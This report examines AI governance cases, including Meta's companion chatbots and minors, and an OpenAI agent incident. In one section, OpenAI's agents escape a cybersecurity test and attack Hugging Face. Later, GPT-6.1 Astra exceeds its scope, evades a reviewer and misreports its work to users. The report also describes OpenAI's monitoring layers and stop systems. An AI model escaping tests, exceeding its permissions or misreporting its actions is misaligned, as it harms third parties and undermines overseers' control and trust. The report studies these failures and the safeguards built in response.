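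Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. Her answer implies that Kwon did not confirm what Altman had told her. The public therefore knows the legal department's position mainly through Murati.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He sent the memo to three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, shortly before the four of them removed Altman in November 2023. Altman's alleged statement was therefore among the reasons for dismissal presented to the directors.

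The memo adds little independent evidence, judging by Sutskever's sworn answers in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that every screenshot in the section came from Murati and said he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, he said he had believed at the time that he knew, but later realised he had only heard it from someone else. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

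If the screenshots contain Kwon's own messages, they are still better evidence of his opinion than anyone's memory. Murati's account also has some credibility. She now runs a competing AI company and testified that Altman had undermined her, but she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She presented the incident as an example of bad management, and a witness trying to destroy Altman would probably have said more.

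Her testimony doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. When Sarah Eddy, an OpenAI lawyer, asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the safety board, he replied, "I don't know." Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asserted in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review, but he did so while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour for his opinion on how non-profits should be run. Schizer's role, Piedmont Exedra explained, was to assume that Molo's facts were true and say what followed from them.

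On that assumption, Schizer said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This is close to Campbell's argument about India, but it adds that directors can tolerate a mistake about risk more easily than a false statement about whether anyone has checked, because directors who cannot trust such statements have to verify everything themselves. Schizer's opinion is worth considering, but it adds no evidence about what happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

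At least three versions fit the known evidence:

- Altman told Murati that the model needed no review, and OpenAI released it without one. The company then bypassed its own procedure on a false pretext.
- Altman said so, Murati checked with Kwon, and the model went to the safety board after all. In that case her doubt worked, and the episode is a near miss.
- Altman misunderstood something that Kwon had told him. GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of a model that the board had already reviewed, so whether it needed a new review was a reasonable question for a lawyer, and Altman may have heard a firmer answer than Kwon gave.

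Murati's testimony counts against the last version only in part. She could say that Altman's statement was untrue, but not whether he knew it.

In his reported answers at the trial, Altman defended his honesty in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The Daily Journal reported that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie. OpenAI's lawyers dealt with GPT-4 Turbo more directly, by showing how little Sutskever knew at first hand. In their questions, they suggested that the model might have gone through the safety board and that Altman might have supported this, but a lawyer's question is not evidence of either.

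### The verdict

The jury did not resolve any of this, because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. It had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for about two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he had missed a three-year time limit and that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

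Altman and OpenAI therefore won without a court deciding whether Murati, Campbell or McCauley was right. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jurors also never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties.

Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled what happened at the safety board. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. The testimony about safety reviews was relevant to Altman's honesty and OpenAI's commitment to its mission, but jurors could have decided for either side without agreeing on what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* described the case as heading to a higher court. An appeal over the time limit would not address the safety reviews either, unless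 Musk won it and obtained a new trial.

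## Companion chatbots at Meta and adult content at OpenAI: warnings about minors and dependence

Staff at Meta and later at OpenAI objected to things their companies intended chatbots to do, whereas the Bing and GPT-4 cases concerned unintended faults, such as insulting users, and whether anyone had checked for them. Meta was building companion chatbots, which play a character and talk to users like a friend or romantic partner. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" in which ChatGPT would have erotic conversations. The objectors at both companies worried about children, but they also argued about what adults should be free to do and what a company should be willing to sell.

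### What Meta's staff wrote in early 2024

The evidence about Meta comes from internal emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained for a lawsuit against the company. They became public in a court filing on 26 January 2026. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described them the next day in an article that DZRH News republished as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

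In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters under 18, which Sinha did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors".

Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual conversation might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. He asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? He also said that a public backlash was inevitable.

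Other staff wanted parents to be able to turn off the chatbots. In March 2024 one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's managers had refused, "stating Mark decision". According to the same exchange, staff were then working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

At least part of the launch came after the warnings, since Sinha was writing about whether to create and market a product, and the romance chatbots were still in development in March. Some of these messages may have been sent shortly after Meta first released its companions in early 2024.

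### What colleagues attributed to Zuckerberg

The state alleges in its filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. His views appear only in other people's accounts, which don't all agree.

In a February 2024 message, an unnamed employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted the companions blocked from sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. He also reportedly accepted Sinha's and Davis's point that adults should not be able to have romantic interactions with under-18 characters.

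According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg took a more permissive position. He wanted to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

The best evidence of an override is the exchange about parental controls, but it is third-hand, since an employee was reporting what the generative AI managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Zuckerberg may well have made that decision, but managers also sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument he has hardly followed.

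Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He added that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. This is a fair correction to headlines such as *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens* (Gairola, 2026), because Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with the staff on one of their main objections.

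In Stone's reply, "younger users" could mean everyone under 18 or only the younger teenagers mentioned in the February message. A ban on explicit conversations could still allow romantic ones, and the statement did not address the refusal of parental controls. By citing Zuckerberg's directions in the company's defence, Stone also confirmed that the chief executive had helped set the limits.

As for the cherry-picking, the state naturally filed the messages that helped its case, but Meta has the rest and could publish any that change their meaning. Meta had earlier tried to keep its chatbot records out of the lawsuit, telling the court in October 2025 that producing them so close to trial was "entirely infeasible". Torrez won that argument at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

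### The product in 2025

The product did not follow whatever Zuckerberg directed in February 2024. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages. A letter from state attorneys general, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published, cites a user-made schoolgirl character that engaged in sexual role-play with a tester posing as a school principal. Parents could not turn the companions off, and the attorneys general also complained that Meta's guide to generative AI for parents did not mention companionship or romantic role-play.

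So the objection that Zuckerberg reportedly accepted had also failed, although it wasn't overridden. Perhaps nobody implemented his direction in the chatbots, or perhaps the safeguards existed but did not work. An objector who has persuaded the chief executive may reasonably stop arguing, and then nobody checks whether the product has changed.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's official chatbot guidelines called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta replied that it was changing its policies and that this approval had been an error. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025), an AI-generated summary for its AI incident monitor, adds that Meta's legal and ethics teams had approved the policies. Such a summary is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the approval had passed internal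 review and would be hard to call a drafting mistake.

The guideline is also compatible with what Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. Others have said he opposed explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but a conversation can be "romantic or sensual" without being explicit. The people who wrote the rules may have thought they were applying his limit.

In January 2026, about a week before the filing became public, Meta announced that it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready. This went further than the parental switch that staff had asked for two years earlier. By then the company had faced two newspaper investigations, criticism in Congress and an approaching trial, so it is unclear how much the original warnings influenced the decision.

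### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico had sued in December 2023, before the companions were released, over the design of Facebook and Instagram and Meta's claims about their safety. Chatbots entered the case late and remained a small part of it. In the first trial, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for 75,000 violations of consumer protection law. On 6 August 2026, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The state's slides on the case, New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), don't mention chatbots, and the $942 million total can't fairly be treated as a penalty for ignoring Sinha and Davis.

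Biedscheid briefly addressed chatbots in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He noted that Meta had spent much of both trials explaining how often adolescents get around its age checks and safety tools, yet had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using chatbots as instructed. He held that such misuse was to be expected.

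Biedscheid therefore ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexual or romantic interaction with a minor. The second order covers what Sinha had called indefensible 31 months earlier. But Biedscheid made no finding about the staff's warnings or about who had rejected them, so the state's account of Zuckerberg's role is still an allegation.

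Torrez counted the chatbot limits among the most important parts of the ruling (KRWG, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. "We remain confident in our record of protecting teens online," it said in a statement (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

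### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's adult mode in October 2025. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI planned to relax some of its safety restrictions so that ChatGPT could sound friendlier or more "human-like" and "verified adults" could have erotic conversations with it. The combination raises concerns about dependence because a warm, attentive chatbot that also offers erotic conversation is close to being a companion.

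Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed Adult Mode. She was concerned about users' well-being and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), a short item in an e-commerce newsletter. Altman defended the feature as part of treating users like adults.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February, citing anonymous sources. OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, and TechSpot reported that the decision was not due to any issue she might have raised. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," Beiermeister told the Journal, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male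 Colleague*.

There is good evidence that the safety executive opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode" and that OpenAI fired her, but none that it fired her because of her opposition. Some coverage invites the reader to connect the two, such as Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which mentions her opposition in the headline and has the words "This is shady" beneath it. The order of events proves very little. An executive who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can pursue a doubtful complaint more eagerly when the person accused has become inconvenient. The date of the complaint, the investigator's findings and OpenAI's handling of similar complaints would help to decide between these explanations.

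The dismissal may still have discouraged later objections. Colleagues who don't know what is in her personnel file see only that she opposed the chief executive's project and then lost her job, and they may conclude that she was fired for objecting.

OpenAI had announced adult mode but not yet launched it when the Journal reported on it in February. Beiermeister had objected to a plan that had not been carried out, so the dismissal does not make this an override either.

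### Why testing settles so little

An engineer can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot will play a 15-year-old in a romantic scene, but it is much harder to find out whether months of such conversations, or of romance with an adult character, harm a real 15-year-old. The harm builds up slowly, and most users may never experience it. The teenagers who use a companion most may also have been the loneliest to begin with, so simply comparing heavy and light users would be misleading.

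A hypothetical example shows how hard such harm is to detect. Suppose that 2 per cent of teenagers become seriously withdrawn in any six months, and that a companion chatbot raises this to 2.2 per cent. Among a million teenage users, that would be 2,000 more cases. Researchers would need to follow about 80,000 teenagers with the chatbot and as many without it for six months to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would also have to give the chatbot to children they suspected it might harm. An ordinary A/B test of a week or two would not detect the harm, though it might show that teenagers liked the chatbot.

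The social media evidence in the New Mexico case shows how long such questions can go unanswered. According to a Meta presentation from August 2022, 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, a group that an average would hide. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, said that Meta commonly relied on "very short-term experiments" instead of measuring long-term value.

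Another expert, Zachary Ward, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's young people to estimate the longer-term effects. Among 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern, he estimated that 21 per cent would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts answered that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court preferred Ward's analysis in 2026, after teenagers had used Instagram for well over a decade. People deciding on a companion chatbot in early 2024 could not have had comparable evidence about it.

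Clegg could not have proved that teenagers would use the companions mainly for sexual conversation, and the generative AI group could not have proved that the teenagers wouldn't be harmed. In practice, a manager will always launch such a product if they require data before restricting it, and will never launch it if they require proof that it is safe.

### Findings and values

Each of these objections combines a claim that evidence could check with a judgement that it could not.

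| Objection | What evidence could show | What remains a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Davis: no under-18 romantic characters for adults | Whether the chatbot still plays them; whether such role-play makes the abuse of real children more likely | Whether to sell it even if no real child is harmed |
| Clegg: sexual talk may dominate teenagers' use | What share of their conversations turns sexual | What Meta should want to be known for |
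| Meta staff: let parents switch the chatbots off | How many parents would do so, and how many teenagers would get round it | How much say parents should have over a 17-year-old |
| Beiermeister: child safety | How many minors get past the age check | How many are too many |
| Beiermeister: users' well-being | Whether some adults become more isolated or dependent over months | How far to protect adults from their own choices |

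An objection based on a value judgement is no weaker than one based on measurement. Sinha's use of the word "defensible" mostly expressed a value judgement, and most people would agree with it without asking for a study. Zuckerberg reportedly accepted that objection. The company reportedly rejected staff's request for parental controls, although the case for them was more practical and staff could have tested them with a few thousand families.

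The other side was making value judgements too. "Choice and non-censorship" and treating users like adults are principles, not findings that the product is safe. They justify letting adults have racy conversations with a chatbot, but they don't justify refusing parental controls, because a switch that turns off a 14-year-old's chatbot gives parents a choice without censoring any adult.

Adult mode depends on separating adults from minors, and OpenAI could test a good deal of this in advance. If a million minors tried to enter and the age check wrongly admitted 2 per cent, 20,000 would get in. A stricter check might admit only 5,000 but wrongly turn away another 5 per cent of adults. If 50 million adults wanted the feature, 2.5 million more would be refused something they are entitled to. Testing can measure these error rates, but someone still has to decide which mistake is worse. For Facebook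 and Instagram accounts in New Mexico, Biedscheid chose to protect minors, using a rule that Meta itself had proposed. When Meta believes that a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat that person as a minor until they prove otherwise.

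## OpenAI's 2026 model tests: warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack

In 2026 two OpenAI employees warned about how the company tested its newest models before release. The New York Times reported on 29 September that they had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### The emails and the answer

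Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that the employees were concerned the models "were not being appropriately monitored" during tests meant to gauge their abilities and secure them. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The employees said that no additional security protocols followed.

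The evidence is stronger for the warning than for what happened next. The reporters saw messages containing the warning, but they relied on the employees for the claim that nothing changed. The employees spoke anonymously and may not have known about every measure the company took. In the full article, which DT Next republished, two employees also said that staff had raised such concerns for months and that OpenAI had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

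The executives replied to the employees and gave a reason for refusing, although the headline says that OpenAI "ignored" them. If the executives had authority over the tests, this was an override. The employees had objected to the testing, and the executives connected it to the launch by citing the release date.

The Times did not name the executives who replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

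OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. In the remarks the Times printed, he did not deny or explain the exchange with the two employees. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed, so OpenAI had good reason to point out any error.

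The Times also reported that in July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The reporters saw these messages too, but annoyance with outsiders who break in doesn't show that he dismissed warnings from his own colleagues.

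### The attack in July

During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks independently) left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had not intended this and that the agents were trying to complete the tests. A research model that the company did not plan to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before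 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

The Times opened its article with the ignored warning and then described the attack. This order suggests that executives could have prevented the attack by heeding the warning. That is true only if the tests lacked monitoring that could detect the escape and someone would have been willing to stop the tests after an alert.

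OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company had a system for reading models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had used it mainly on employees' coding sessions "rather than research workloads". If this was the gap the two employees had in mind, they were right about it.

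There is also some evidence that monitoring would have detected the escape. In August OpenAI said its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of that system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the expanded version raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

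These are OpenAI's own results, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so they should do well on it. The 30-hour figure is also hard to match to OpenAI's timeline, in which the agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems about 76 hours later. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape in the replay, or the monitors may have missed the first contact.

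It is much less certain that anyone would have acted on an alert, because OpenAI's staff had already seen several signs of trouble:

- In late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and added restrictions, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

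The agents were back on the internet within a day of that restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI said that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July how significant the agents' behaviour was.

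Improving a monitor does little to stop escapes if staff let the test continue after most alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor detects 90 per cent of escapes but staff stop the test after only 40 per cent of genuine alerts. The company then stops 36 per cent of escapes (0.9 × 0.4). A perfect monitor would raise this only to 40 per cent, whereas stopping the test after 90 per cent of genuine alerts would raise it to 81 per cent with the existing monitor.

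The executives' answer to the emails may have made staff slower to stop a test, because people who know that tests must finish in time for a release have a reason to let a doubtful run continue. But no published evidence shows that the on-call staff knew of the exchange or felt such pressure on 27 June. They may have thought the activity was harmless.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so one refusal by OpenAI's executives does not fully explain the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety record, told the Times that OpenAI had "very bad security" but that its competitors were not much better.

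Better monitoring would probably have given OpenAI a chance to stop the attack, but after what happened on 27 June, it is hard to be confident that the company would have used it.

### What is unknown about the emails

The Times paraphrased the emails without publishing them, so "appropriately monitored" could refer to software that reads the models' reasoning, better network logs or more people on call. If the employees asked for someone to watch what agents did during cybersecurity tests, they had described much of what OpenAI later built. A general expression of unease would have given the executives less to act on, though they could still have asked what the employees wanted.

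"Months before" July could mean January or early May, which would have given OpenAI either half a year or about two months to extend its monitoring. The earliest unauthorised internet access in the company's timeline dates from 26 May. Executives who replied before then were probably responding to a prediction, while any who heard the concern in June could have checked it against an actual escape.

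It is also unclear which models the employees meant. The executives cited a release date, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The emails may have concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, or a model that took no part in the attack. The distinction matters less if OpenAI monitored all its tests the same way.

The outside review does not fill these gaps because its three reviewers studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and not what executives had done with warnings months earlier. According to the review's introduction, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The company could answer most of the open questions by publishing the emails with the employees' names removed.

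### Why a check at release comes too late

In the earlier cases, a review just before launch could at least have protected the public. In July, the harm happened during the tests OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a release needs. The main model was not a candidate for release, so no launch review was due, and a safety officer with a veto over every launch could not have used it.

A launch review might also have examined a safer system than the one OpenAI's researchers were running. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If these figures, which come only from OpenAI, are right, customers would have received the far safer system.

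OpenAI's rules focused on release. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It required safeguards during development only for models at the more dangerous "Critical" level, whether or not it planned to release them.

A check at release is still useful for products such as companion chatbots, whose harms appear mostly once many people use them. But a company also needs a check before it runs a powerful model with its safeguards off. Reviewers wouldn't yet have results from that test, so they would have to ask what the model can access, who can stop it and whether anyone is monitoring it, the last of which is a question the two employees had raised.

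### Monitoring and pauses after July

OpenAI began shutting down the cybersecurity evaluation on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

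OpenAI also changed its procedure for handling alerts. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, on-call staff let a run continue after confirming that the activity was real. The new rule would probably have required them to pause it if the alert had counted as serious enough.

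In August these requirements covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. That is a lot of extra computing across a whole research programme, and it gives some idea of how much the employees' request might have required.

By late October the monitoring had four layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out. Diario TI describes how they work:

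1. Inexpensive classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
2. Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case and can read the agent's whole history.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

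OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the activity they judge harmless.

A real escape had occurred on 20 September, when a model in training got around the new barriers and gained limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The monitors' performance here is better evidence than the replay because the incident was new. But the barriers had failed again, and the Times reported that a retrospective review had found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected.

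The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. A few days earlier, OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). The executives who answered the emails had put the schedule first, but the company accepted delays after the attack.

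In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job gets an identification number, and that the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough.

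If OpenAI meets all its targets, it will stop a dangerous job about an hour after a monitor detects it, but the targets don't help with jobs the monitors miss. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. The company says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so that group's involvement is optional. Its new incident procedure also covers employees who notice a model misbehaving. The two people who wrote the emails had warned about inadequate monitoring, and OpenAI's description of the procedure does not say what executives must do with such a warning.

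*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. By then OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for a month.

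## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release stopped by internal findings

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its staff had found that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits users set and at reporting its own work. Because OpenAI acted on these findings, the decision is a useful comparison with launches that went ahead despite internal objections.

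### What the tests found

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out complex tasks with little human help and planned to offer it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had stopped the release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the Journal reported that the safety team had seen the model continue tasks without asking permission, use external tools when this was unsafe, and misinform users about what it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, also citing the Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

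GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping a model within its scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

For example, an agent repairing a program might find that it needs a locked file. A lazy agent would give up and say so, while a persistent one would try other ways to get the file, including using a colleague's password it had come across. Training that rewards finished repairs regardless of how the agent got the file encourages both persistence and using the password. If the agent then reports only that the repair is done, the user has no reason to check how it got the file.

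OpenAI had set a high standard for comparison four weeks earlier, when *Path to Astra* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the company's "most aligned model to date". One test began just after an automated reviewer had blocked one of the agent's actions. The agent could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry much the same command or exploit a badly configured system to get round the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reported that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. In another test, researchers gave models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

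The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result with GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of AISI's simulations, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have realised it was in a simulation. But the results show that OpenAI's perfect scores did not cover every way a model can exceed its scope, and that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, had some of the same fault that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

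### Who stopped the release

Jain, the only person OpenAI put forward to explain the decision, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to "security concerns voiced by its researchers", which suggests that people objected and the company acted on their objections. The AP did not name the researchers or say what they had asked for. Alternatively, the model may simply have failed a blocking evaluation.

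OpenAI has not said who first raised the problem, whether anyone argued for release, or who made the decision. A head of safety systems would be the natural spokesperson no matter who decided. The Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive or a delegate the final say, probably applied, because OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards at that level had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by attackers. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at the same level, its failure to stay within scope was evidence that it did not meet a formal requirement, whereas the testers who disliked GPT-4o's tone in 2025 had no such requirement to cite.

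If product managers wanted to launch the model and safety staff persuaded the chief executive to refuse, the case shows that a safety objection can prevail at OpenAI. But if everyone who saw the results opposed the launch, it doesn't show how the company would handle a disagreement.

### Compared with the GPT-4o update

The clearest difference from April 2025 is the quality of the evidence. The case against launching then rested on testers' impressions, but by September 2026 OpenAI had tests for the faults in question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on respecting warnings, deception in coding, and honesty when a search tool is broken. A manager could compare the new model's results with the old one's and see how much worse they were.

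After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, and also over testers' negative impressions even when the measurements looked good. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is consistent with the first promise, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the second, because here the measurements were bad.

OpenAI was also under more outside pressure than in April 2025, when few people outside the industry were worried about sycophancy. In the days before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and it had paused training of its most capable models. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier. Altman had endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the decision, when Altman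 was also to open OpenAI's annual developer conference. If a customer's agent had exceeded its authority in October, OpenAI would have struggled to explain why it had released a model with that known fault.

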